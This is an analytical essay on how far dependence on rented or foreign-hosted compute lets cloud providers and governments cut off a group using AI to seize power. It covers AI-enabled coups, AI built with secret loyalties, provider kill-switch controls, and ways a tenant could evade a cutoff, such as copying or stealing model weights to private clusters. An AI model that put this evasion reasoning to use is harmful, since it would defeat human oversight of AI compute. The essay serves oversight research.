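# Rented and foreign-hosted AI compute: who could cut off a group seeking power, and how easily

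## What does a group depend on when it runs AI on someone else's computers?

Compute means the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence and the data centers that power and connect them. Few organisations own much of it. Most rent from a provider, a company that owns or operates data centers and sells access to them. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A data center may be in one country (the host state) while its provider is subject to the laws of another (the home state), most often the United States. A tenant, a customer whose AI runs on these machines, can therefore lose access to them through someone else's decision.

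That possibility matters for power seekers, people or small groups who try to take or keep political control illegitimately. They have always needed supporters, but some researchers now think AI could do the supporters' work. AI needs compute to run, so a power seeker who replaced human helpers with AI would depend on whoever owns or hosts the machines. A provider or a government could then end the attempt with a cutoff, a deliberate act that takes away the group's access to compute or to the supplies that keep it running.

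Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The group needs the compute throughout its attempt.
2. Other people control that compute.
3. Those people would notice what the group was doing and choose to act.
4. They would act in time.
5. The group has no substitute to move to.

All of these must hold for us to conclude that a cutoff would stop the group. If one or two don't, we can still conclude that the threat of a cutoff would slow the group or force it to take expensive precautions.

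### Why AI might replace a coup leader's supporters

The argument answers a claim by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that sufficiently capable AI could replace people who refuse to cooperate with a leader, so the leader would no longer have to win them over. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and workers to run the economy, and that any of these people can refuse. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power handed it back because discontent was so widespread.

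The three authors have in mind many copies of AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies, assuming each uses about as much computation as a human brain. They describe three ways such AI could help somebody seize power, and a cutoff would affect each differently.

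A head of state might openly fill the army and the ministries with AI that obeys one person, an arrangement called singular loyalty. The ruler would then need compute indefinitely, because the AI is the workforce. If the compute were cut off, the AI officials and censors would all stop running, and the ruler would have a serious problem within hours. Robots that carry their own chips are a partial exception.

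Someone inside an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into an AI, so that it appears to serve its buyer while working for somebody else. The plotter needs compute to train the system, but afterwards the copies run inside the institution that bought them, on compute that the institution pays for. Closing the plotter's own account would not stop them. If the buyer were an army, for example, somebody would have to find out about the secret loyalty and then switch off the army's systems.

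With exclusive access, a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design. That takes a lot of compute, but perhaps not for long, since the group can still use a finished plan after losing the compute. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson followed Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* in describing a military coup as an effort to convince soldiers that the plotters have already won, and he suggested that a well-placed tenth of the army might be able to do this. A group with exclusive access could rely on its AI for months of preparation and hardly at all during the coup itself, so the premise that it needs compute throughout is weakest in this case.

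Forethought treats dependence on outsiders as a safeguard. The remedies it lists include support for a compute supply chain that spans several countries and "vertical disintegration", which here means leaving the stages of making and running AI to separate companies. On this view, sharing a model widely may not be enough, because a small group with most of the compute for running the model could still keep the best capabilities to itself.

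### What the compute does

Developers use compute in two phases, training and inference. During training, thousands of chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it to other hardware. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question, write a program or control a machine. If a group loses its data center but has saved the weights elsewhere, it still has its model but may lack the compute to do much with it. A few servers will run a few copies, which might be enough to draft a strategy but would not be enough to replace a civil service.

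Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that advanced models are normally trained and run in data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips. Developers rent, they explain, because these data centers cost a great deal to build and large operators can build them more cheaply. Chip counts have grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI itself reported 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to inference for around a billion users.

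OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so other companies control their compute. The same is presumably true of most smaller groups. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

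The premise that the group has no substitute looks weaker. Most AI compute probably does not go to the leading labs, as Epoch AI also found, so a displaced tenant might try to rent some of the many remaining chips. But much of this capacity must belong to the same five companies, and the leading labs may take a far larger share of AI compute within a few years.

### From an account to a building

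How much control a group has over rented compute depends on what it rents. It has the least control when it calls a model through a provider's interface. Other companies hold the weights, machines and software, so if its account is closed, the group immediately loses access and has nothing to move elsewhere. Often one company supplies the model and another supplies the machines. Microsoft, for example, uses its chips in the United Arab Emirates to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. Even the model's developer may have little control over the machines in such arrangements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the developer may be unable to switch that compute to its own research.

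Renting the machines themselves gives a customer more control. It brings its own software and weights, and it can keep copies of both elsewhere. The provider keeps the hardware and the control plane, which is the software that manages accounts and permissions and starts or stops machines. Providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use these to tell a large training run from inference and to measure how much compute it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot check finer details, such as what data a model learned from. A plotter's inference might look much like a ministry's chatbot in these records. Heim and colleagues nonetheless want providers to enforce AI rules by restricting access for customers who break them.

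A very large customer may rent a whole cluster. The provider still has much the same technical powers, but the bargaining changes because the provider could lose a large share of its income and the customer would struggle to find a million chips elsewhere at short notice. Competitors also make these deals with each other. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

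A customer can also buy its own chips and place them in someone else's building. No outside company then runs the control plane, and the landlord cannot lock the customer out through software. But the landlord can still cut the power or cooling, unplug the network, or refuse to let the customer's engineers in.

A company that owns its data centers has no landlord who could cut it off. Google and Meta both own data centers with huge numbers of chips, and their labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, run on them. Neither lab gets all of its parent's compute, so a conspirator inside one would depend on colleagues and superiors rather than an outside supplier. Heim and colleagues count such in-house computing as compute provision, so that a company could not escape oversight by calling its use internal. The owner of a data center also still needs electricity, a network connection,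 replacement chips and the tolerance of the host country's government.

### Who could interrupt a cluster in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 (the UAE's national AI company), OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco launched it in May 2025 with the country's president present (mohamedbinzayed.ae, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'*, 2025). G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it (Gulf Business, *Stargate UAE*). Khazna, a G42 company, is the developer of the buildings (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). It has finished the first two, with room for 200 megawatts of computing, and they are entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

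The site is a good example because its partners have published who does what. Nothing about the site suggests that any of them wants to seize power. Suppose a tenant rents part of the cluster from Oracle, an American cloud company. Seven parties could interrupt the tenant's work.

| Party | At this site | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Oracle, alongside OpenAI | Accounts, permissions, and the software that starts and stops machines |
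| Building owner | Khazna, part of G42 | Doors, cooling, and power inside the site |
| Utility | The operators of the power plants and lines | Electricity arriving at the site |
| Network carrier | The operators of the cables to the campus | Traffic between the cluster and everyone outside |
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | The territory, the police, permits, and the local companies |
| Home state | United States | Orders to American companies, and licences to export chips |
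| Chip maker | Nvidia | New chips, spare parts, repairs and software updates |

These suppliers differ a good deal in how precisely they can cut off a single customer. Oracle could close one account without affecting the others. A utility that cut the power would shut down the whole site, including software that hospitals or banks run there, which is a reason to expect it to hesitate. At full size, the campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, going by the figure in Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Few backup supplies could carry that load for long. If a carrier cut the cables, the machines would keep running, but nobody outside could reach them. Nvidia could mostly restrict only the supply of new chips, since a tenant can keep using working ones until they fail or become outdated.

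Each of the two governments can give the companies orders. International law recognises both claims, since a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often the two claims overlap. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024, and looked up who ran each one. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. The figures are rough, because investment stands in for computing capacity and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. Still, they suggest that Abu Dhabi's situation is fairly ordinary. A country can build a large data center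 at home, and a foreign government can still have a legal claim on the company running it.

Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim alone does not let a government restrict the use of a data center. Its ability to do so also depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Some of those agreements already exist in the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents the campus as part of a technology framework between the two governments. Microsoft, which runs separate data centers in the country, needed American export licences for its chips there. The earlier licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, and those Washington approved in September 2025 allow 60,400 more, all on strict security conditions. After consulting both governments, Microsoft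 and G42 have also bound themselves to meet or exceed American standards for physical security, export controls and checking who their customers are.

Governments could use the same controls for reasons unrelated to stopping a coup. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* uses the term "AI coercion" for the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation.

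The seven parties may also not all act independently. G42 is a national champion, and the crown prince of Dubai, who is also the defence minister, attended the Stargate launch, so Khazna would be unlikely to defy its own government. The US government has authority over both Oracle and Nvidia. In a crisis, the US and UAE governments could end up controlling the decision to cut off a tenant, and a tenant on good terms with both would have much less to fear from the other parties in the table.

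An enemy of the host state can also interrupt a cluster by attacking it. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and the fighting damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Their services had still not fully recovered by September (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). A month after the strikes, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it on a map beside an air base where American aircraft are stationed. Sources told Reuters that planners were now redesigning the single Stargate campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

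## Which groups that might seek power depend on rented or foreign-hosted compute?

Whose cooperation a group would need to run advanced AI depends on who owns its machines, where they are and how many it wants. The table sorts the main candidates, using real companies and governments as examples because some of their arrangements are public. There is no evidence that any of them plans to seize power.

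| Group | Example of its position in late 2026 | Who could cut it off | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of an AI developer that rents | Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of their compute and rent from several, mostly American, companies | Cloud providers, landlords, the US government | High |
| Leaders of a company that owns its compute | Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Meta about a tenth | Their own colleagues, utilities, the home and host states | Low |
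| Heads of state, or factions in an army or intelligence service, that buy cloud services | The US Defense Department buys from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | The providers and, for a faction, its own superiors | High for a faction, lower for a leader who can give the provider orders |
| Ruler of a state that hosts foreign-run data centers | The United Arab Emirates hosts clusters that American companies run | The provider, its home state, the chip maker | High, although the ruler controls the site |
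| Private group with neither a state nor a data center | A thousand chips might rent for $4 million to $8 million a month | Whichever provider it uses | High for large projects, low for small ones |

### Developers that rent

Anthropic's dependence is the best documented, because the company had to describe its suppliers when it filed to go public in October 2026. One supplier is a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the large Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers in Memphis. According to a May 2026 SpaceX filing, excerpted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for some of the capacity at both sites, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice.

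The deal has since grown. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, reports that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The monthly bill would reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the chips, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither company may cancel during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one agreement and in March 2027 for the other. After that, either company can again cancel with 90 days' notice.

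Even a large customer has less bargaining power when compute is scarce, because the provider risks less by removing a tenant when others are waiting. Cape Fear Advisors cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other uses for the capacity because AI compute was so scarce. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Musk had written a few days earlier that SpaceX had asked for the short rental term and "might need it back" if compute became very tight. Money seems to have mattered more than personal dislike, since Musk rented to Anthropic after once calling its AI "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026).

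The right to cancel would do little to stop a power seeker, because a cancellation takes effect after three months and an attempt might take only a few weeks. To act in time, a provider would need a breach of contract by the tenant or a government order, or it would have to lock the tenant out and defend itself in court afterwards.

Anthropic has longer contracts with the big cloud companies. According to a Reuters report on a draft of its filing (KSL, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*), Anthropic expected to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years, regardless of how much it used their machines. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) adds two newer cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. By November, Anthropic's commitments of every kind came to about $895.4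 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Anthropic may not get all the compute it has agreed to pay for. About $213.8 billion of the total covers arrangements that someone has a right to terminate, or that will begin only if certain conditions are met, such as the supplier raising the money or getting permits. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers might leave it with compute that was "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build rival AI, and Anthropic acknowledged that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These are warnings about business risk, and companies selling shares list every risk they can think of. But a supplier that could restrict Anthropic's compute for commercial reasons could presumably also do so for political ones.

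Using several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. According to Forlini, the company spent years writing software that assigns work to different chips at different clouds. This probably helps more with inference than with training. In BCLP's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), the lawyer Richard Werner explains that developers fit their models and training software closely to one kind of chip, so moving the work elsewhere takes a lot of engineering. Inference has the same problem to a lesser extent.

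Some sites are also too big to replace quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana gave Anthropic the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly two fifths of all the compute Anthropic used. If Amazon had cut off access to the campus, Anthropic would have needed to find that much computing power at companies whose customers were already competing for it. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it "some cushion, but not unlimited cushion". He also warns that capacity under contract may not yet have power or permits.

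Anthropic is trying to depend less on its competitors. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and dedicated buildings, while outside partners secure the land and power and manage the sites. It has also leased equipment through the chip company Broadcom. Neither side can cancel those leases unless the other defaults, so they are much harder to end than the SpaceX deal. These arrangements would make Anthropic less reliant on the cloud companies' control planes, but the partners who run the buildings could still turn off the power.

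OpenAI is in a similar position. Its main providers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and it signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. It reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts. Microsoft has an unusual advantage over OpenAI. Werner wrote in April 2026 that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and could sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud. If those rights survived a dispute, Microsoft could stop renting machines to OpenAI and keep running the models itself. The two companies renegotiated their agreement that month, so these terms may have changed.

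### Companies that own their compute

Google depends on others far less. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, more than any other company, and attributes the lead to chips that Google designs itself. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million.

Plotters at the top of either company would still have to find idle machines. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and much of the rest runs products such as recommendation systems. A secret project that needed a few thousand chips might go unnoticed, but one that needed a million would take machines away from paying customers or popular products, and many people would ask why.

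Even Google rents some compute. Euronews' *Google rents SpaceX/AI supercomputers for $920M a month* (2026) reported that Google will pay SpaceX that sum through June 2029 for about 110,000 chips, though 90 days' notice will be enough to end the deal after 2026. Google could manage without these chips, since they add only a little to what it owns. Whoever runs SpaceX is in the opposite position from Anthropic, because they have their own compute and can also decide whether two competitors keep some of theirs.

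Other parties can also have claims on a data center that a company owns. Epoch AI notes that outside investors partly own some of the data centers it attributes to SpaceX's AI lab, and that companies sometimes pledge their clusters as collateral for loans. Investors and lenders might be able to sue a company for misusing the machines, but they probably couldn't switch them off themselves.

### Governments, armies and host states

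Governments publish much less about where their AI runs. The United States is a partial exception. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud services under a joint contract worth up to $9 billion. Armed forces also have their own data centers, and outsiders can't tell how much military AI would keep running without the cloud companies.

A faction of officers that used such services for a coup would depend on the provider and on the officials who manage the department's accounts. An American president would have more control, because the companies are subject to American law and would have to decide whether to refuse his orders. A prime minister of another country who rents from the same companies can give orders to their local staff but has no authority over their headquarters.

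The UAE's rulers, and others who host foreign-run clusters, control the site but not the software or the supply of new chips. China's leaders are less exposed to being cut off by foreign hosts. Epoch AI thinks most of the chips Chinese companies own are probably in China, though these companies also rent some compute abroad. Many of the chips they own are still American designs, so a foreign government can affect future supplies.

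### Where the compute is and who owns it

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), distinguish three things that people often conflate: where the data centers are, the provider's home country, and the chipmaker's home country. A state might have plenty of compute within its borders but control very little of it because the providers and chipmakers are foreign.

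The best current data covers who owns AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Because chips take months to install, perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were working. Five American companies owned most of the total. Epoch AI doesn't break down its ownership figures by location, and its separate survey of large data centers covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

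Data on location is older and less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025, but the dataset probably covered no more than a fifth of the world's total. Richardson and colleagues found that American operators run many of the data centers in other countries, so the American government's reach is almost certainly wider than the location figures suggest.

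How easily a displaced tenant could replace its compute depends on how much it needs. At the end of 2025, the equivalent of at least six million H100s was probably in use outside the five leading developers. A group that wanted a thousand could look among hundreds of owners, but one that wanted a million would find few sellers. Prices have also been rising. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute under long contracts.

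### How much compute would an attempt need?

Whether a group needs rented or foreign-hosted compute depends mostly on how many copies of the AI it wants to run. We can make a rough estimate from figures that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published in early 2025 about the service running its V3 and R1 models. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They are no longer among the best, but few developers have published such complete figures for a working service.

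Over 24 hours, DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The chips read 608 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and wrote 168 billion. Each user received about 20 tokens a second, much faster than a person can type. From this we can work out how many copies a chip can serve at once:

- 168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,814 chips ≈ 1,070 tokens per second from each chip
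- 1,070 ÷ 20 tokens per second ≈ 54 copies running on each chip

A thousand chips could therefore run about 50,000 copies in parallel. That figure is probably too high for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. DeepSeek's users mostly had fairly short conversations, while an agent may need to keep a whole software project or a long investigation in memory, which leaves room for fewer copies. If each chip could support only a tenth as many, the group would have about 5,000 agents. Larger models would lower the number, and newer chips and better software would raise it. The right figure could easily be outside this range, but the range is good enough to compare a small group with a frontier developer.

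| Compute | Equivalent in H100s | Agents it might run |
|---|---|---|
| A small private cluster | 1,000 | 5,000 to 50,000 |
| Colossus 1 | about 300,000 | 1.5 to 15 million |
| Project Rainier, end of 2025 | about 500,000 | 2.5 to 25 million |
| Colossus 2, planned size | about 1.4 million | 7 to 70 million |

The cluster sizes are Epoch AI's estimates, and the last column assumes that every chip runs the same model as efficiently as DeepSeek's did.

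Many groups could afford a small cluster. In June 2026 Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX about $3,800 a month for each chip, and Google's deal works out at about $8,400. At those prices, a thousand chips would cost between $4 million and $8 million a month, although SpaceX's chips differ from DeepSeek's and a small customer might pay more. The cluster would draw about 1.1 megawatts if it were as efficient as OpenAI's data centers, roughly as much as 900 American homes. A wealthy person, a criminal organisation or an intelligence agency could buy the chips outright and run them in an ordinary industrial building, so no cloud provider could close their account.

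Five thousand agents could do much of the preparation for a coup, such as reading intercepted messages, writing propaganda, looking for weaknesses in government computers and working out which officers might be persuaded to join. But they couldn't replace a government, and a ruler who wanted one agent for each of a million officials would need 20,000 chips on the optimistic estimate and 200,000 on the cautious one. That might be an overestimate, since an agent works through the night and could do more than one official's job. Even so, that many chips would fill a large data center, and it would be very difficult to buy or rent them without a major supplier knowing.

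Small groups also lack an advantage in model quality. An open-weight model is available to everybody, including the government that the group hopes to overthrow, and the government can run far more copies. Future open models will be better, but both sides will have them. Training a superior model in secret is not realistic at this scale. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would take around 19 months to train a model that would already be years out of date.

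The group might do much better if it stole a leading developer's weights or got them with an insider's help. It would then have thousands of copies of one of the world's best models on machines that no provider controls. The developer would still have more copies, but that may not matter much to a group that only needs a good plan or a way into the army's computers. A senior employee of a company that rents all its compute could also avoid the company's heavy dependence on its providers by copying the weights to a private cluster.

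Groups can also avoid depending on rented or foreign-hosted compute by getting somebody else to run the AI, for example by putting a secret loyalty in a system that an army has bought. The groups that can't avoid this dependence are those that need a very large AI workforce of their own, such as a ruler replacing the civil service, or need to keep training better models than everyone else.

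## What stops when access is cut, and what keeps running?

Suppose a ruler has replaced much of the civil service with AI that runs on 100,000 rented chips, and the provider decides to end the arrangement. Nobody has to visit the data center. The provider has five software controls and would probably use several of them together:

1. Suspending the account stops the ruler's staff from logging in, starting new machines or changing anything. Depending on the provider's systems, machines that are already running may carry on.
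2. Revoking permissions stops the ruler's programs from using the provider's other services. An AI official might still be running, but it couldn't open the tax records if they were in the provider's database.
3. Stopping the machines ends all training and inference on them. Everything in their working memory disappears, including half-finished tasks, and a training run loses its progress since the last save.
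4. Closing the network leaves the machines running but separates them from everyone outside. The AI could go on drafting orders, but no ministry would receive them.
5. Locking storage puts the saved weights and records out of reach. If the files are encrypted and the provider manages the keys, disabling a key makes them unreadable even to someone who has the disks.

The order of these steps can matter. A provider worried that the tenant would copy its weights elsewhere would want to close the network and lock the storage before the tenant noticed. One that expected a criminal investigation would lock the files rather than delete them. Each step is a software command, so a provider that had decided to act could probably finish within minutes or hours.

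### Why a breakdown does less than a deliberate stop

All five controls belong to the control plane. The machines and disks that do the customer's work make up the data plane. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains the difference with the example of launching a new machine. The control plane finds a physical server with room, connects the new machine to the network, attaches a disk and issues credentials. The machine then has what it needs, and the data plane takes over.

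AWS keeps the two apart because control planes are more complicated and fail more often. According to AWS's *Static stability*, a machine that has already started can keep running, and even reboot, without the control plane. It uses the last settings it received. A deliberate stop is different because the provider uses a working control plane to send new settings.

A broken control plane might delay a cutoff. AWS's *Appendix A* explains that changing a customer's permissions is a control-plane action, and AWS warns that physical servers may not receive updates, such as new firewall rules, while the control plane is impaired. A provider might then have to send someone to unplug cables.

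A fault in October 2025 tested how well the separation works. It struck AWS's Northern Virginia region, one of the company's many groups of data centers worldwide, late on 19 October, Pacific time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Two copies of a program were updating the addresses at the same time. One had fallen behind and replaced a new list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date, leaving no addresses, so programs that needed the database couldn't find it.

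Machines already running in the region kept working throughout. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but launches of new machines took about 14 hours to return fully to normal. The program that manages the physical servers had lost contact with them, and when it tried to reconnect to so many at once, its attempts timed out before they could finish.

Some running systems also deteriorated. Redshift, an AWS service for analysing large amounts of data, gives its machines credentials that expire. When some machines couldn't renew their credentials, software tried to replace the machines, but the replacements didn't start. AWS restored the last of these systems early on 21 October, more than a day after the outage began. A provider could presumably cause the same slow decline on purpose by refusing to renew credentials or replace faulty machines, although stopping the machines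 would be much quicker.

The outage also affected customers whose machines were far from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, Redshift users in every region couldn't run queries if they signed in with a common type of credential, because a defect made the software look up their user groups in Virginia. Some customers couldn't log in to the website for managing machines in other regions. For nearly three hours, customers couldn't open or read support cases. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but faulty account data caused it to block legitimate users.

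AWS lists several other services that customers use worldwide but whose control planes are in Virginia, including the one that manages accounts. Customers in any region also rely on Virginia when they create or delete a "bucket", a container for stored files, because no two buckets may have the same name.

AWS reported no harm to machines already running in other regions, so the outage is weak evidence that a fault in Virginia could stop a cluster abroad. It is better evidence about a deliberate cutoff. If a ruler rented from AWS in three countries, Amazon would still manage the accounts centrally and could suspend them without help from anyone in those countries.

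### What the provider can see

A provider needs a reason to use these controls, and it can see only part of what a tenant is doing. Heim and colleagues describe four roles that providers could play in overseeing AI:

- As securers, they protect weights and AI systems from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they store information about who uses how much compute, which lets investigators link an AI system to real people afterwards.
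- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether large projects follow the rules.
- As enforcers, they restrict or withdraw compute. They might refuse to run an unlicensed model, for example, or disable an AI that spreads like a computer worm.

Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board, and banks keep records and act against illicit payments. Cloud companies themselves have legal duties to detect and report images of child sexual abuse.

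Comparing compute providers to banks is too optimistic for inference. A bank knows who paid whom and how much, but a provider's usage records would look much the same whether the ruler's AI was answering letters about pensions or choosing which opponents to arrest. Providers may not even be able to tell training from inference reliably, since Heim and colleagues say the methods for doing so still need to become harder to fool.

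The provider may therefore learn more from a tenant's identity than from its workload. If the tenant is a ministry whose government has just cancelled an election, the provider can learn of the cancellation from the news. A private company acting for the same ruler would be harder to recognise, which is why customer checks matter so much in this scheme.

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the US government was starting to require such checks. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

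Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a customer's data from the company operating the machine, would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing it. Part of this now exists. Nvidia offers free monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence to owners, operators and tenants of its data center chips. On its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. An Nvidia server compares a signed record of the chip's settings with the expected values, either daily or on demand. But a chip can pass this check whatever model it is running, so a provider would still learn little about the ruler's plans.

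### What moves and what doesn't

A tenant that loses its machines may still have its model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying the file would take less than half an hour:

- 2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

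Real transfers are somewhat slower, and the tenant would have to make the copy before the provider locked the storage. A government's records could take much longer. A petabyte, 500 times as much data, would take just over nine days on the same connection. The 100,000 chips can't be copied, so the ruler would have to find others.

That was difficult for most of 2026, but the market loosened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" after years in which demand had seemed insatiable. According to TMTPost's report on SpaceX's rent cuts (2026, in Chinese), which summarised findings by the research firm SemiAnalysis, SpaceX had lowered the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers were paying. Anthropic had also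 decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants for about $5 an hour each, with delivery in early 2027.

Parekh (2026) suggests in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia could free capacity for American developers, at least in the short term.

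Some rents have risen. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, higher than a week earlier, while the price of the more expensive B300 had fallen. The same day, Elon Musk said that rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk sells this capacity, so he has an interest in describing demand as strong.

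A small group that lost a thousand chips could probably replace them fairly quickly in this market. The ruler would find it harder, because although two clusters like the one Anthropic gave up would provide 100,000 chips, a tenant who signed in late November would have waited until at least January to use them. A developer partway through a large training run would have even fewer options, because training needs many chips with fast connections between them.

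The AI officials could run in smaller clusters, since each copy of the model can work separately. At $10 to $12 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost between $730 million and $880 million a month. If the government rented them in lots of 5,000 from different companies, twenty providers would have to accept a customer that another provider had just removed. The ministries would have no AI staff for the weeks this took, and a government that had dismissed its human staff might not survive that long.

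### Owning chips without spares or support

If the ruler owned the 100,000 chips, a cutoff would work much more slowly. The chip maker could stop supplying spares, repairs, updates and technical help, but the machines would still be running the next day. They would wear out over time, and we can estimate how fast from a training run Meta did in 2024.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of that run, lists the faults on a cluster of 16,384 H100s over 54 days. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of these interruptions to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' high-speed memory. Suppose each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip:

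- 220 ÷ 16,384 chips ≈ 1.34% lost in 54 days
- 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% lost per year

A ruler losing chips at that rate would have 91,000 after a year and about 75,000 after three.

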